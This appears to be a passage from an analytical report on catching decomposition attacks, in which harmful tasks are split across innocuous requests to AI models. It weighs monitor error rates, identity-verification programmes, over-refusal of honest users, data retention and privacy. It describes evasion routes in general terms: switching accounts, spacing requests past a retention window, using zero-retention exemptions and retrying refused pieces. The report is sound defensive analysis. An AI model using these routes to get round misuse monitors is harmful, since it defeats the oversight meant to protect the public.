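Both account-based designs treat each account as one person. This is wrong when an attacker uses many accounts or a reseller's customers share one. Brown and colleagues reply that switching accounts takes time and money and may itself look unusual. That is reasonable, but its force depends on how easy accounts are to get.

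The clustering monitor and the trained search can work without the sender's identity, but all the pieces must still pass through one provider that stores them. Liao and colleagues list split identities among the gaps in their method. A provider that searched only one user's history, perhaps for privacy reasons, would lose the main advantage of linking by content.

Magnet depends most on prior knowledge of attacks. The other designs leave the final decision to a model that can in principle recognise a goal nobody anticipated, though they too learned what to look for from known attacks. Expert lists therefore best suit a few very serious harms whose components specialists already understand. For the many less common frauds and intrusions, someone would have to keep writing new lists.

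A provider could combine the two kinds of link, for instance by keeping a record of components for each cluster of related requests as well as for each account. This might catch an attacker who changes accounts and still give reviewers a clear reason for the flag. None of the four studies tested this.

### The cost of errors

At a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent, the clustering monitor would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. It caught 65.8 percent of campaigns, but these two rates aren't enough to calculate what share of its flags would be correct. Brown and colleagues count false positives per conversation and catches per campaign, and a single refusal anywhere in a campaign's many conversations counts as a catch.

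If a million harmless conversations arrived along with 100 campaigns of ten conversations each, the monitor would catch about 66 campaigns. If it flagged one conversation in each of those campaigns, 66 of its 14,766 flags would be correct, or 0.4 percent. If it flagged all ten, 660 of 15,360 would be, or 4.3 percent. The published rates fit both cases, so they don't determine the precision even when we know how common attacks are. The false-positive rate might also change with the mix of traffic, since new traffic alters the clusters.

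The trained search counts both rates per request, and Magnet counts both per scenario, so for these we only have to assume how rare attacks are. If 1 user in 1,000 were an attacker, Magnet's results would imply that about 2 percent of the users it flagged were attackers. If 1 request in 1,000 belonged to a harmful task, fewer than 1 percent of the flags from the trained search with Llama 3.1 8B would be correct. Precision was high in both studies largely because about half the test cases were harmful.

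Whether such numbers are acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. A precision of 2 percent may be fine if a flag only selects a case for a more careful automatic check. That precision would be much harder to justify for the 2025 buffer, where one wrong label blocks an honest user from then on.

Small error rates also add up for people who use a service often. If the clustering monitor wrongly refused 1.47 percent of harmless conversations at random, someone who had 100 such conversations would have a 77 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, the errors would probably fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security staff. The harmless traffic in the test came from general coding and web tasks, so the error rate for those people could be far higher.

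## Identity checks, access rules and privacy

A provider can judge an ambiguous request better if it knows something about the person who sent it. In Bayes' rule, facts about the user change the prior odds, and the requests supply the likelihood ratio. A provider that has checked someone's passport and employer can reasonably answer questions from them that it would refuse from a stranger. It can also recognise the same person in a later session.

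The connection between a person and their requests breaks easily, though, when people open new accounts, buy resold access or use several providers.

### How easily people can multiply an identity

| Identifier | What it takes to get another | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Usually an email address | Almost nobody |
| Payment method | Another card, or someone willing to lend one | People without a bank card |
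| Device or security key | The price of a new one | People who share a computer |
| Government ID | A forgery or an accomplice | People without papers, or with good reasons to stay anonymous |
| Organisation | Registering a company and perhaps giving it a track record | Students, freelancers and hobbyists |

In a 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues suggest that providers use stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities harder to obtain. Banks already have to verify their customers by law, so a provider that ties accounts to a payment method might rely partly on the bank's checks.

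All these identifiers fail when an attacker takes over a real customer's account. A security key helps prevent this but does little to stop someone from opening ten accounts with ten keys. The identifiers that are hardest for one person to get many of also exclude the largest number of honest people. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore ask for strong proof of identity mainly from people who want more help with hacking than an ordinary account provides.

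### Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the hacking safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. It has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to intrusions, confirming weaknesses | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
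| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give a business registration number and attest to their own security measures. Red Team Access requires stronger evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

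OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual members go through a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. For organisations, OpenAI approves only defensive and authorised work by the customer's own personnel. It can suspend access at its sole discretion, and its usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

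Both companies restrict resale. OpenAI's customers may not share or sell their access without written consent. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients. In what it calls a "managed" service, the client never writes a prompt or reads the model's raw output, and receives only finished work that the approved firm's staff have reviewed. Whoever writes the prompts should therefore always belong to an organisation Anthropic has checked.

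There are also technical rules, because a contract won't deter a thief. In Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access permits only API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) that expire within seven days, which makes a stolen key worth much less to a reseller. From 15 December 2026 it will permit no API keys there, which is already the rule for the two higher tiers.

Verification can also raise the share of attackers among unverified users. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with a dual-use technique and 10 of them are attackers. If 9,000 of the honest people verify themselves and none of the attackers do, attackers make up 1 percent of the remaining 1,000, up from 0.1 percent of the original group. That makes stricter treatment of unverified users easier to justify, but it would still affect 99 honest people for every attacker.

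Checking a passport also doesn't establish what someone intends to do. An employee of a respectable firm may misuse its access, and a government can set up a real company. Anthropic therefore also considers whom an applicant serves and whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. This probably reduces the risk of diversion but also turns away some legitimate defenders because of their location or clients.

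### Refusing more of the pieces

A provider could instead refuse more dual-use requests from everyone. There is some evidence that this would hinder attackers. In Brown and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology questions, the success of splitting correlated strongly with the share of subtasks that the strong model answered.

If a model refuses each piece of a task with probability *r*, independently of the others, refusals stop an attacker who needs several pieces more often than an honest person with one question. The attacker gets all *k* pieces with probability (1 − *r*)ᵏ, while the honest person gets an answer with probability 1 − *r*. At the outright refusal rates that Liao and colleagues measured (11.1 percent for DeepSeek's chat model and 1.8 percent for GPT-5.2), an attacker who needed five answers would get all of them 56 percent of the time from DeepSeek and 91 percent from GPT-5.2.

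However, attackers can try again. If a second attempt at each refused piece had the same independent chance of success, the figure for DeepSeek would rise from 56 to 94 percent. An attacker can also take the refused piece to an open model. Honest people's projects often need five answers too, so refusals compound for them in the same way, and they are less likely to think of rewording a question until the model answers it. Wider refusal might therefore do more to stop a conscientious student than a persistent attacker.

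Few measurements of this burden exist beyond tests such as Anthropic's on coding prompts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic as saying that, in real traffic, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 sent under 5 percent of sessions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards cover hacking, biology and chemistry.

The share of sessions rerouted to the older model isn't a false-refusal rate, since some of those sessions may have been malicious and the older model could still answer. But unless attacks are very common, most of the rerouted sessions must have come from honest users. If close to 5 percent of all sessions were rerouted and 1 in 1,000 was malicious, at least 98 percent of the rerouted sessions were innocent.

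Rerouting an ambiguous request to a weaker model seems better than refusing it, because an honest user still gets an answer and an attacker gets only as much help as the weaker model can provide. Rerouting fails when the weaker model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, which is quite likely for a simple subtask.

Verified access spares some professionals these burdens, but not all. Anthropic warns that approved members may still have permitted work refused or blocked, but doesn't say how often. The programme isn't available on the free plan, and individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, so a student who wants to practise writing exploits alone can't get that tier. Approval for security work doesn't relax the safeguards on biology.

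### Rules on keeping conversations

A monitor can use a customer's identity to help link steps only if it still has the earlier ones. Many businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept both for 30 days when customers use its Mythos-class models, regardless of any earlier agreement, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

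Business customers objected, particularly in regulated industries. In September, Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that eligible organisations could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention until it had built a system that stores the data with the customer. OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), but it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

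These exemptions make providers vulnerable to decomposition attacks again. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the older safeguards for zero-retention customers screen each request individually. An attacker inside an exempt company, or someone with its stolen credentials, could therefore split a harmful task across separate requests without leaving the provider a history to search.

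When Anthropic published the application form *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero retention weren't eligible for its verification programme. Now those with an exemption can use the programme's models for internal work without retention. Their users have relaxed safeguards and leave no record with Anthropic, so Anthropic relies heavily on having vetted these organisations well.

Ordinary consumers don't have this choice. The June rule didn't affect them because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

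### The privacy objection

To link the steps of an attack, a provider has to keep and search the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. It can't keep only suspicious conversations, because a well-made subtask doesn't look suspicious. If 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker, then for each attacker the provider must examine the conversations of 99,999 other people. Those people may have asked about an illness, a debt or a divorce, and businesses enter medical records and confidential plans.

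Searching stored conversations can be more intrusive than storing them. A monitor of this kind is meant to infer a user's unstated purpose from scattered questions, so it could also reveal that someone is pregnant, planning to leave their job or talking to a journalist. People who know about the monitoring may stop asking such questions, and that loss is hard to measure. Even if the provider does nothing wrong, thieves can steal stored conversations and courts can demand them. Anthropic worries about compelled access when it vets applicants, and its customers can reasonably worry that Anthropic will be compelled to hand over their conversations.

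Providers can reduce the intrusion on privacy in several ways, but each makes some attacks harder to catch. The simplest is to delete conversations quickly. Anthropic's 30-day retention period would have been barely long enough to detect and investigate the 2025 espionage campaign, and a patient attacker could spread a task over a longer time. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, seven linked pieces gave a 44 percent probability that the sender was an attacker. If the sender spaced them ten days apart, a monitor with a 30-day memory would never have more than three at once, and the probability would be only about 0.1 percent. The attack would then take two months, though, and that delay can help defenders.

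Anthropic also limits who can read the conversations it retains. By default no employee can, and a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. These limits protect users from curious employees, but software still searches everything. At the error rates of current monitors, most of the people whose conversations reached a reviewer would probably be innocent. Strict limits could make it harder for investigators to find attacks that the software missed. Anthropic found several of the operations in its threat reports through a tip or an internal investigation.

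Providers can also study traffic in aggregate. Brown and colleagues mention Clio, a 2024 system that groups millions of conversation snippets to find coordinated abuse, and note that its developers published no figures on how well its detection works. Aggregation can reveal that many accounts are behaving oddly without exposing any one person's conversation. But a campaign of seven requests is unlikely to stand out among millions, and the provider still has to examine individual accounts before banning anyone.

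### Leaving the data with the customer

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced systems designed to link related activity across sessions without the provider storing the conversations. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across sessions and, when they find one, create an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The public beta opened on 23 November.

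OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in much the same way, except that OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's staff still don't receive the content, but a customer who thinks the alert is wrong can choose to share the evidence.

Attackers often claim permission that a model can't verify. The customer can check such claims more easily than the provider can, since a bank's security team, for example, knows whether the bank ordered a penetration test. Customer review should therefore work well against rogue employees, stolen credentials and agents that exceed their instructions.

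Alerting the customer offers much less protection when the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the people who planned the attack and Anthropic has to rely on their account. OpenAI's version is safer in this respect because it has a separate signal. Both companies also limit who can use these systems, which should help.

Separate storage may also hide an attack spread over several customers. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the system would connect accounts belonging to different organisations. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's version, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Two halves of an attack on the same model could then end up with different companies.

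### What providers tell one another and governments

Attackers who use several providers create the same problem on a larger scale. Providers share information, but most published examples involve findings about an operation that one of them had already noticed. Anthropic, for example, shared technical traces from the 2025 espionage campaign and warned other developers about the dating-app network.

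Providers also share some information with governments. Anthropic involves the US government in reviewing applicants for its highest tier. OpenAI must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention. The reporting duty is workable partly because a single image can be illegal by itself. It would be much harder to write a law requiring providers to report the pieces of decomposition attacks, since each piece may be a question that thousands of people ask.

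The same difficulty limits voluntary sharing. If one provider answers the question about batteries, another the one about motors and a third the one about sensors, none of them has a reason to alert the others. To link the questions before anyone became suspicious, the companies would have to pool their ordinary users' conversations, or at least a searchable version of them. This would extend the privacy problem to every customer of every participating company. Providers also have less to share when customers store their own data. OpenAI, for instance, might have only a category and a severity.

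More modestly, providers could compare only the identities or payment details behind banned accounts, not the conversations. This could stop a banned customer from moving to another provider under the same name. But it would not stop an attacker who hasn't been caught yet, and a mistaken ban at one company could shut an innocent person out of all of them.
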